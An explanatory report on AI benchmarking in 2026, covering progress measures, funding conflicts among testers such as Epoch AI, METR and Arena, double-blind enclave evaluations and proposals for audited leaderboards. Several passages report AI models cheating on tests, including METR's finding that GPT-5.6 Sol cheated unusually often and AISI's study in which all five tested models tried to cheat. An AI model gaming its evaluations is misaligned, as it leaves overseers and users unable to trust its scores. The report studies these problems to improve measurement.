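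The chart covers only 13 models, so the steeper line probably rests on a few of them. It may also have a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the old rate was unusually slow, and the new one will last only until OpenAI has caught up. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, log-perplexity fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. The next few models should help settle the question by showing whether the rate slows again.

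Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his own company's loss curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss is easy to game and misses the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He also argued that such a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat.

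Strong evidence supports the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch AI's scale, that 22-point improvement, which did not show up in the loss, was larger than the 17-point difference between o3 and GPT-6 Astra.

Kaplan's second objection concerns a different kind of gaming from that in a product launch, where a company wants its model to look good. Under an agreed limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is so that it could keep going. It could choose text that its model predicts badly, or stop pretraining early and make up the difference later. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into pieces in different ways and can't all use OpenAI's private code as the test. It is therefore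 most useful for following one company's pretraining over time on a fixed text, which is how OpenAI has used it so far.

The break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in the ECI or in METR's own index, the MCI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested as a possible explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model that predicts text less well could then keep up on benchmarks by making better use of longer reasoning. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

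### How fast is progress?

All these measures indicate that models became much more capable in 2026, and some of the evidence is hard to attribute to a flaw in a test. Contamination can't explain how a model proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The share of freelance projects that human judges accepted rose to six times its initial level. In OpenAI's own research, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Other factors, such as better harnesses, also affect all these figures, but the figures don't share the weaknesses of SWE-bench.

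There is no sign that progress is slowing. When scores on a benchmark level off, it is usually because the benchmark is nearly saturated or its remaining items are faulty, and the same models keep improving on other tests.

The evidence that progress has sped up is weaker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal information. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Even the low end is an acceleration, but the estimate relies on the ECI's assumption about equal steps. Outsiders also can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The sevenfold figure from OpenAI's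 loss measures something narrower and may include a period of catching up. Together, the two figures make some acceleration likely but don't establish how large it is.

Forecasts of when AI will take over whole jobs are even less reliable. They usually extend a trend from tasks that a program can grade, but models are much worse at more open-ended work. If models improve at the same rate on both, as METR found in 2025, the forecasts are too early by a fixed amount. With a doubling time of four months, even Naam's 33-fold gap would amount to about 20 months. If models improve more slowly on open-ended work, the error will keep growing. Nobody has yet tested enough generations of models on such work to know which is the case.

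## Who pays for the tests, and how independent are the testers?

AI companies write or pay for many of the tests they advertise. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the people who wrote the benchmarks in 2025 model announcements worked in industry, 39.0% at universities, 10.1% at non-profits and 0.4% in government. Industry's share was 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025, and 64.5% for those that Western companies highlighted. "Industry" here includes firms that sell data as well as firms that build models.

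Each kind of tester has something to lose by publishing a result that a developer dislikes.

| Tester | Main income | Possible cost of an unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
| Model companies, such as OpenAI | Sales of models | Lost sales, unless the result is about a rival |
| Data vendors, such as Scale AI | Sales of training data to developers | A customer |
| Leaderboard companies, such as Arena | Investors and paid tests for developers | A customer |
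| Non-profits, such as METR and Epoch AI | Donations, sometimes paid work | Early access to models, sometimes a contract |
| Universities | Grants and public money | Little directly, though researchers may want company funding or jobs |
| Government institutes, such as AISI | Taxes | Access that developers give voluntarily |

Testers can also gain from publishing unfavorable results. Customers and donors have little use for a tester that never reports any, and an academic can build a career on exposing flaws in a famous benchmark.

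A conflict of interest gives testers a reason to favour one result over another, but it doesn't show that a published result is wrong. Evidence of bias would include a score that outsiders can't reproduce, or a model that does better on questions its developer has seen than on equally hard questions the developer hasn't seen.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't mention that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch had asked before the announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before unveiling o3 in December. According to a forum user's timeline in *bruce's Shortform*, the first acknowledgement appeared in the 20 December version of the FrontierMath paper, which thanked OpenAI for its support.

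That version did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But the contract was only part of the reason. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and that many of them did not know.

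OpenAI owns the 300 FrontierMath problems it originally commissioned. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the text of 50 problems without their solutions. By the time Epoch AI tested a Google model in 2025, OpenAI had the text of all 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 247 of them. It also had the text and solutions for 30 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected version.

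Epoch AI had not yet set aside any of these solutions when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was verbal. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that made the original complaint, pointed out that breaking a written promise would be a bigger legal risk for OpenAI.

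The access could help OpenAI even if it kept that promise. The company could read the solutions to problems its models had failed, work out which reference answers were wrong, and adjust its harness to suit the rest. Knowing which failures to ignore would have been useful, since 42% of the problems turned out to be faulty. Its rivals could study only the few public problems.

Epoch AI looked for signs of an advantage by comparing OpenAI's models on held-out problems and on the others, and found no statistically significant difference. The comparison is sensible, but it could easily miss a moderate effect. For a model that solves 30% of the problems, the gap between its scores on 53 held-out problems and on the other 247 has a standard error of about 7 points, so a real advantage of 10 points would usually go undetected. For Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI also has the text of every problem and could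 ask mathematicians to solve them, so the comparison tests only the value of having the solutions.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's money has not bought it better scores from Epoch AI. Epoch AI published a score of 11% for o3-mini when OpenAI was reporting 32%. When Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark, an Anthropic model ranked first. The clearest harm was to the contributors, who had agreed to write problems without knowing which company would own them.

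### Tests that developers order

Epoch AI also tests models for a fee. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* states at the start that Google commissioned the work and that Epoch AI kept editorial control. Deep Think set records on FrontierMath at the time, scoring 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4. But the report also describes failures that Google would probably not have advertised. The model invented references to mathematical papers, failed all ten attempts at each of two older Olympiad problems, and got a school arithmetic problem wrong.

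Deep Think was available only through Google's app, so four Epoch AI employees entered the problems by hand. The model sometimes gave the right answer in the wrong format, and Epoch AI decided to accept these answers. This added eight correct answers in Tiers 1 to 3 and one in Tier 4, where the score would otherwise have been about 8%. Epoch AI said it had required the format only for its own convenience and intended to grade other chat-only models the same way. The decision seems reasonable, but a tester making such a decision might be more generous to a paying client without noticing, so it helps that Epoch AI published the numbers.

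xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and says it publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, which is one problem out of 48. Connection errors had affected eight of the problems, and Epoch AI generally marked such problems as wrong. If Grok 4 would have solved all eight, its score would have been 19%. A tester determined to please its client would probably have waited for a better connection.

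Two unflattering reports don't rule out the subtler problem of selective testing. A developer usually has its own results before it decides whether to order an outside test. If developers order tests mainly for models they expect to do well, the published reports will give too favourable a picture of their models in general, even if every report is accurate.

The general conflict-of-interest statement in Epoch AI's *Our Funding* discloses that the organisation has contracts with large AI companies and government offices and owns shares in AI and semiconductor companies. It promises impartial research but sets no specific rules, such as who may work on a funder's model. Epoch AI's *Support Us* goes further by committing the organisation to disclose industry sponsorship and data-access agreements. It also lists full editorial independence among the things Epoch AI considers before accepting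 a project. The page names paid or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but gives no amounts and may omit projects worth less than $30,000. The 2026 projects with OpenAI include a "FrontierMath Data Audit".

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donations. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of the larger donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. That total includes $22.7 million given in October 2026. Epoch AI could therefore probably manage without any one AI company as a client, but it would struggle without Coefficient Giving.

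### METR's agreement with OpenAI

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free computing from these companies, in the form of tokens for running their models. The companies also decide whether METR can access a model before its release.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. In return, METR got access to the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness, answers to a questionnaire about risks, and information about incidents inside the company.

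METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review was to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve METR's conclusions about safety. It reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR can freely publish any part of the evaluation that relies only on information that is now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

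This right covers some of the most important parts of the post. Other testers can estimate a model's time horizon once it is on sale, but they can't check two of METR's judgements. METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. It relied partly on the incident reports when it judged that OpenAI would probably have noticed more dangerous behaviour.

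There is no sign that OpenAI softened this post. METR reported that the model cheated unusually often and declined to endorse any of its estimates of the model's time horizon. But readers see only what a developer has approved, so they would probably never learn of a conclusion that a developer had blocked.

METR had addressed part of this problem in an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted text, but they know whether METR considered it important.

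*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says METR has not meant to claim to audit anyone or provide meaningful accountability. A company that presented a METR evaluation as an audit would therefore be claiming more than METR does.

### Arena as a business

Arena depends much more directly on the companies it ranks. It began as a Berkeley project, became a company in April 2025 and launched a paid testing service that September. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the service sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of a model's performance, drawn from Arena's community of users. Arena's customers also compete for the top of its public leaderboard. Its January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with.

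The company has raised $450 million in its three main funding rounds:

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | paid service not yet launched |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | more than $100 million |

The first valuation is calculated from a Reuters report that the figure had tripled in about eight months by January. LMArena announced that the January investors included the University of California's own investment arm. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Both have also invested in companies that Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla Ventures in OpenAI.

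Arena's annualised revenue, which is a recent period's income scaled up to a full year, is less secure than the term may suggest. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription. A large developer that was unhappy with Arena could therefore cut its spending quickly. The valuation, at about 30 times annualised revenue, also assumes that customers will spend much more.

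Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Unlike the agencies, Arena bases its scores on blind public votes, so its staff can't simply give a customer a better score. But they do decide how often each model appears and how private testing works, and the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed that these rules can favour some developers. That dispute concerned events before the paid service existed, and nobody has shown that paying customers get better public scores.

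LMArena promised to remain "neutral, open, community-driven" when it became a company. It has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because its paid reports would be worth much less if buyers stopped trusting the public rankings. Competition gives it less of a reason, because Yupp, the only other startup that ranked models by public vote, closed in March 2026.

### Scale AI and Meta

According to The Next Web, Angelopoulos has said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Mercor and Surge, which sell developers human help with training their models. Scale AI also makes tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

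Selling training data and running benchmarks creates several conflicts of interest. A hard exam written by specialists is good advertising for a company that sells data written by specialists, because it shows developers what their models still can't do. A company with inside knowledge of a benchmark could also sell training tasks that closely resemble it. The data business is also worth far more than testing. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, about ten times Arena's, so a company in both markets has much more to lose from an angry data customer than from a poor benchmark.

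In 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the two organisers of Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, left at the same time to lead Meta's AI work. The exam has a held-out set, but the protection it offers depends on how well Scale AI keeps its test material away from Meta.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Scale AI's leaderboard for the original SWE-Bench Pro, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. Other companies' models have scored much higher with different harnesses, so the lead may depend on which models Scale AI has tested and how. Scale AI also exposed the faults in its own work when it repaired the benchmark, and it reported a near-perfect score for an Anthropic model on the new version. No public evidence shows that Scale AI has passed held-out questions to Meta or sold copies of its benchmarks as training data.

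### Could testers do without the developers?

Testers who work with AI companies defend the practice by saying that nobody else can supply what they need. Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, and that OpenAI contributed technical expertise as well as money. Without that agreement, the benchmark might have been much smaller or might not have existed.

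The argument about money is weaker now than it was in 2024. Epoch AI's latest grant from Coefficient Giving would pay for a great deal of testing, and METR has managed without payments from developers. But METR still competes with developers for staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it needs people who follow the latest safety research closely and might otherwise work for an AI company. A non-profit that refuses the companies' money must raise enough elsewhere to offer competitive salaries.

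The argument about access is stronger. An outsider can pay to use a released model, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, its raw reasoning or a record of what went wrong inside the company. METR considers its arrangement with OpenAI a valuable trial of outside testing that would be harder to organise under formal oversight. METR and its readers would probably have known less about GPT-5.6 Sol if METR had refused the confidentiality agreement.

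To protect trade secrets, a developer needs to be able to remove technical details from a report, but it doesn't need the right to block the tester's conclusions. It also doesn't need to hide who paid, which the FrontierMath contract allowed OpenAI to do.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that they sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". It gave Anthropic credit for committing to third-party audits. The institute itself campaigns for stricter control of AI. Testers are also trying to agree on common standards. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to one, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

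### What governments can demand

A government can fund tests itself and pass a law that requires developers to provide access to their models. The European Union has passed such a law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access through its API or other technical means, including source code.

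The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. These powers are for enforcing the Act and investigating serious risks, not for checking advertised benchmark scores in general, though a misleading score could matter if a company relied on it as evidence of safety.

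The US government's testing institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The UK government's AISI also tests unreleased models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, with their developers' consent. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, so each has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. AISI still reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cheating study had tried to cheat.

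Public money doesn't remove every conflict of interest. A government may want its own country's AI industry to succeed, which is relevant to CAISI because it tests both Chinese and American models. Government testers also need expertise that is scarce outside the companies. Under the AI Act, experts who test models for the Commission must be independent of AI developers. But the Commission's AI Office buys technical advice from METR and Epoch AI. METR has received model access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and Epoch AI has worked for several of the same companies.

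## What would careful measurement require in a competitive market?

The makers of a benchmark can publish its tasks or keep them secret, and either choice weakens the test. Public tasks end up in training data, and outsiders can't check secret ones for mistakes.

Testers also have difficulty keeping tasks secret from the company whose model they are testing. A tester who uses the company's ordinary online service must send the company every question. A contract can forbid the company to keep the questions, but they could still enter its training data by accident. The alternative is to run the model on the tester's own computers, which requires a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and companies guard these closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside tester who has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

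### A test that the developer cannot read

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way around this problem that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The tester cannot see the model's weights, and Google cannot see the questions. Google's partners included the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinates the test.

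The method relies on a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave can also issue a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and any change to the software changes the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares the questions and grading code. Neither side shows the other its secrets.
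2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud provider. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Both sides request the fingerprint and compare it with the one they expect.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange a dummy model and dummy questions to practise with.
5. Both upload their real material, and can black out trade secrets in their code.
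6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code. Software confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model. AVERI used questions from AILuminate, the industry consortium MLCommons' benchmark of how models respond to dangerous requests. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions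 nor the model's answers. AVERI graded the answers in its own test and gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that nobody published a score.

AVERI knowingly accepted several weaknesses in this pilot's setup. Data in an enclave normally stays secret unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break in. Here, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and AVERI also relied on Google's services to verify the fingerprint. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm that the fingerprint was correct. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions.

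The pilot therefore protects well against accidents, such as questions slipping into a training set, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. An enclave on another company's cloud, with an independent service to verify the fingerprint, would remove much of the need to trust Google. The idea also has support from outside the companies involved. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for cases where the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

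A company could load a special version of its model into the enclave, much as Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena. Somebody would therefore also have to confirm that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use.

Double-blind testing also doesn't help outsiders find faulty questions. Publishing a sample would partly solve this. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons has released 1,200, but these come from the practice version, so they are only indirect evidence about the official test. It would be better to use each batch of questions for a limited time and then publish it. If the makers published a cryptographic fingerprint of the batch before testing began, anyone could later confirm that the questions hadn't been changed. Outsiders could then look for faults and recalculate the scores, but only after companies had used those scores in a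 launch. The makers would also have to keep writing new questions.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

In a November 2026 article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, what unstated details its tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the company would also publish a score on those alone. The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE.

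One part of the rule, a public list of the unstated details that hidden tests check, could backfire because it would tell developers what to train for. Putting those details in the task description, as Scale AI did when it repaired SWE-Bench Pro, is safer because every model then gets them.

An audit trail also can't make up for a poor audit. SWE-Bench Pro came with a description of how experts had prepared its tasks, but about 30% of the tasks were still faulty. The audit should therefore happen before release, and AI has made this much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check each task's description, reference solution and grader against one another. A full audit of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. The system in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) records each suspected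 fault with supporting files and an explanation of how it would affect the results, so a reviewer can check it quickly. Wang and colleagues also attack the grader, and propose doing so before any model is tested.

People still have to confirm what the software finds. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had its engineers form their own view of each task before they saw the AI's analysis, which made them less likely to defer to it. But they reviewed only tasks that a filter had flagged. To estimate the error rate for a whole benchmark, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the unflagged tasks. If they check 100 and find no errors, the error rate among the unflagged tasks is probably below 3%.

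After releasing a benchmark, its makers need to number each version and regrade old results when they correct a task. Companies also need to state which version they used. MLCommons already requires anyone who advertises an official AILuminate grade to name the language, the benchmark and its version, the system tested and the date they looked up the result.

TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recommends a note that includes the test procedure, the grader and the computing resources. A company that discloses its settings after the test could still have tried many and kept the best, so the tester should fix them beforehand. The settings for FrontierMath Erdős are already fixed this way. Results at a single budget show only what a model can do for that price, so results at two or three budgets would be more useful. For coding agents, testers could use both a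 shared harness and the developer's own, as the Center for AI Safety did with OpenAI's models.

Testers can count variants by requiring companies to register each one before its first test. Arena could then easily publish the number of variants and the scores of the rejected ones, as Willison requested. Testers should also retest the winner on new tasks, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over.

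Testers should also search every transcript for cheating and publish the score both with and without the suspect passes. Running the tests in an environment with no internet access would stop models from looking up known fixes, though it wouldn't work for tests such as BrowseComp, which require web browsing.

### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on the science of benchmarks, views imperfect tests more favourably. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and regards them as fundamentally broken but fixable.

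In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announcing the book, Hardt argues that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Scores are unreliable because a model's accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over even to a similar one, but the order of the models usually does. The rankings held up even though AI researchers put test data online and competed on the same items for years. Statisticians advise locking test data away, and doing the opposite should have made the results worthless.

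The best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* recounts that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. *ImageNot* (2024) built a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size, and trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

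In the ImageNot experiment, every model learned from the same training data, but companies that build language models choose their own. Hardt accepts that this can distort a ranking, because a weaker model's training may have prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the type of task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The extra training made the rankings agree much better across benchmarks, whereas before it a model's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. After the extra training, a single underlying factor also explained nearly all the differences in scores.

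This is a good way to compare what models could learn to do but less suited to comparing products, because outsiders often can't give a commercial model extra training and most customers use the model as it comes.

Correcting flaws in recent language-model benchmarks has changed the rankings in some cases but not others. The repairs to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings much the same. In contrast, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 switched order when they were tested with a shared harness, Composer 2.5 fell behind two rivals under Cursor's restrictions, and ERNIE dropped from first to last without the items it could recite. Rankings hold when a flaw affects all the models about equally, but the flaws behind these changes affected some models much more than others, which is the kind of advantage that companies competing on a benchmark look for.

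Hardt also warns that rankings combining many benchmarks work like elections and have some of the same paradoxes. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average position on three benchmarks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average position of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join. They lose to both A and B on the first two benchmarks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average position becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model has changed.

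Even a correct ranking is not enough for some decisions. Koyejo compares a ranking to a compass, which can guide a developer towards a better model. But certifying that a model is good enough, or safe enough, requires a score that is meaningful without comparison to other models. A regulator can't judge whether a model is dangerous just from knowing that it ranks third for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Regulators also often have to decide before anyone uses a product, whereas a business can try it before committing.

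### A test that could separate two models

Suppose a tester wants to compare two models that solve about 80% of tasks, with a true gap of 3 points. If each model takes its own random sample of n tasks, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.8, this margin shrinks to 3 points at about 1,370 tasks for each model.

The tester can manage with fewer by giving both models the same tasks. An unusually hard sample then lowers both scores, and only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the gap. If a share d of the tasks is of this kind and the gap is g, the number required is

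n = 1.96² × (d − g²)/g².

| Share of tasks that only one model solves | Tasks for a 3-point margin | Tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (as with separate samples) | 1,370 | 2,790 |
| 20% | 850 | 1,740 |
| 12% | 510 | 1,040 |
| 6% | 250 | 520 |

The last column matters because a margin of error equal to the true gap is too wide to detect that gap reliably. With 510 tasks and two models that disagree on 12% of them, the better model's lead would be statistically significant only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many tasks.

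If 30% of candidate tasks fail the audit, the tester has to write about 730 to end up with 510, or about 3,900 to end up with two separate sets of 1,370.

Published figures give a rough idea of the cost of the smaller design:

| Work | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 730 tasks | $200 each, from Humanity's Last Exam's $500,000 prize fund and 2,500 public questions | $146,000 |
| AI audit | $0.30 each, from Tu and colleagues | $220 |
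| Human checks | 404 hours, as for SWE-Bench Pro V2, at an assumed $100 an hour | $40,000 |
| Running two models on 510 tasks | Up to $300 an attempt, the limit in FrontierMath Erdős | up to $306,000 |

The total is about $190,000 before any models are run and at most about $490,000 afterwards. Writing the tasks could cost much more than the table's estimate, which is based on a prize fund rather than wages. If each task took an engineer a full day at the same $100 an hour, writing alone would cost $584,000. Running the models would probably cost much less than the maximum, which Epoch AI set for unsolved problems in mathematics. Even the higher estimates are small compared with Epoch AI's latest grant of $22.7 million.

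The tester needs the audit because faulty tasks can erase the better model's lead. This would happen if the weaker model passed 7 percentage points more of them than the better one. A difference of that size is realistic, because models' pass rates on the changed questions in Humanity's Last Exam differed by up to 12 points. Faulty tasks that both models fail don't change which model solves more. This fits with work by Hardt's group on why some wrong labels need not spoil a ranking. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes that work.

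AI can't replace all of the human checking either. In the same essay, Hardt notes that models used as judges favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for this with a set of human verdicts, but if the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, adding the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human verdicts.

The design also assumes that each company enters one model. Suppose a company tries 10 equally good variants on the same 510 tasks, and any two of them get different results on 12% of the tasks. The highest-scoring variant's score will be about 1.7 points too high on average, which is more than half the gap the test is supposed to detect.

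### Why a company might refuse

Suppose two rival models would each score 80% under strict rules, and either company could add 4 points with a favourable harness and a lucky variant. If only one company does so, its model appears to lead by 4 points. If both do, the models are tied again, but the companies have spent money and customers have less reason to trust either score. Both companies would be better off under strict rules, but without enforcement, each gains by breaking them, whatever the other does.

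Some companies would also lose out under testing rules even if their rivals followed them. A company whose model does much better in its own harness, or whose score depends on memorised answers, has no reason to want a fairer test. Google volunteered for the double-blind pilot, but it risked little because nobody was going to publish a score.

Buyers could put pressure on companies by refusing to consider scores that lack an audit trail. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model, so companies might respond to their demands. But few buyers can tell a good test from a bad one. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Nick Heiner pointed out that judging a benchmark's methods takes time and expertise, while anyone can recognise a popular leaderboard. A single buyer who checks the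 methods also does all the work, while its competitors share the benefit. Large buyers, such as governments, are the most likely to find this work worthwhile.

A shared standard spreads the cost, and Chandra argues in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* that this makes a community effort more practical than one led by a single organisation. A shared standard can also be partly enforced without a law. For example, MLCommons owns the AILuminate trademark, so it can set conditions for companies that want to advertise a grade. But a company that expects a poor grade can avoid those conditions by choosing another benchmark.

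A law can bind companies that would rather not join a voluntary standard. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. According to MINT Research, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving qualified outside evaluators enough access, information and time. Both measures are aimed at safety, and neither sets rules for the scores in a product launch. Voluntary standards are least likely to be enough for safety, because a company gains little from finding a danger in its own model. Carly Tryens of AVERI complains that such rules require security and privacy during audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

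Legal requirements also raise the question of who chooses the auditor. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested that companies pay into a common fund, or that they pay for an audit but don't select the auditor. Either would weaken the commercial tie between auditors and the companies they test. But once a law specifies a particular score, companies will train towards it, so regulators would need to keep changing the tasks.

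### Slow tests and small companies

Strict testing could be too slow to be useful. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle to double-blind testing was the time people spent on legal agreements and reviewing code. The encryption was a smaller problem, reducing computing power by less than 5%. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about a year after Google released the stable version in July 2025, when customers were already choosing between much newer models. It also used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many processors working together, which the team has not yet tried.

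Testers can do most of the slow work before a model exists, by writing and auditing tasks and agreeing on standard contracts that every developer signs once. Companies could still publish their own scores at launch if they marked them as provisional until an outside tester confirmed them.

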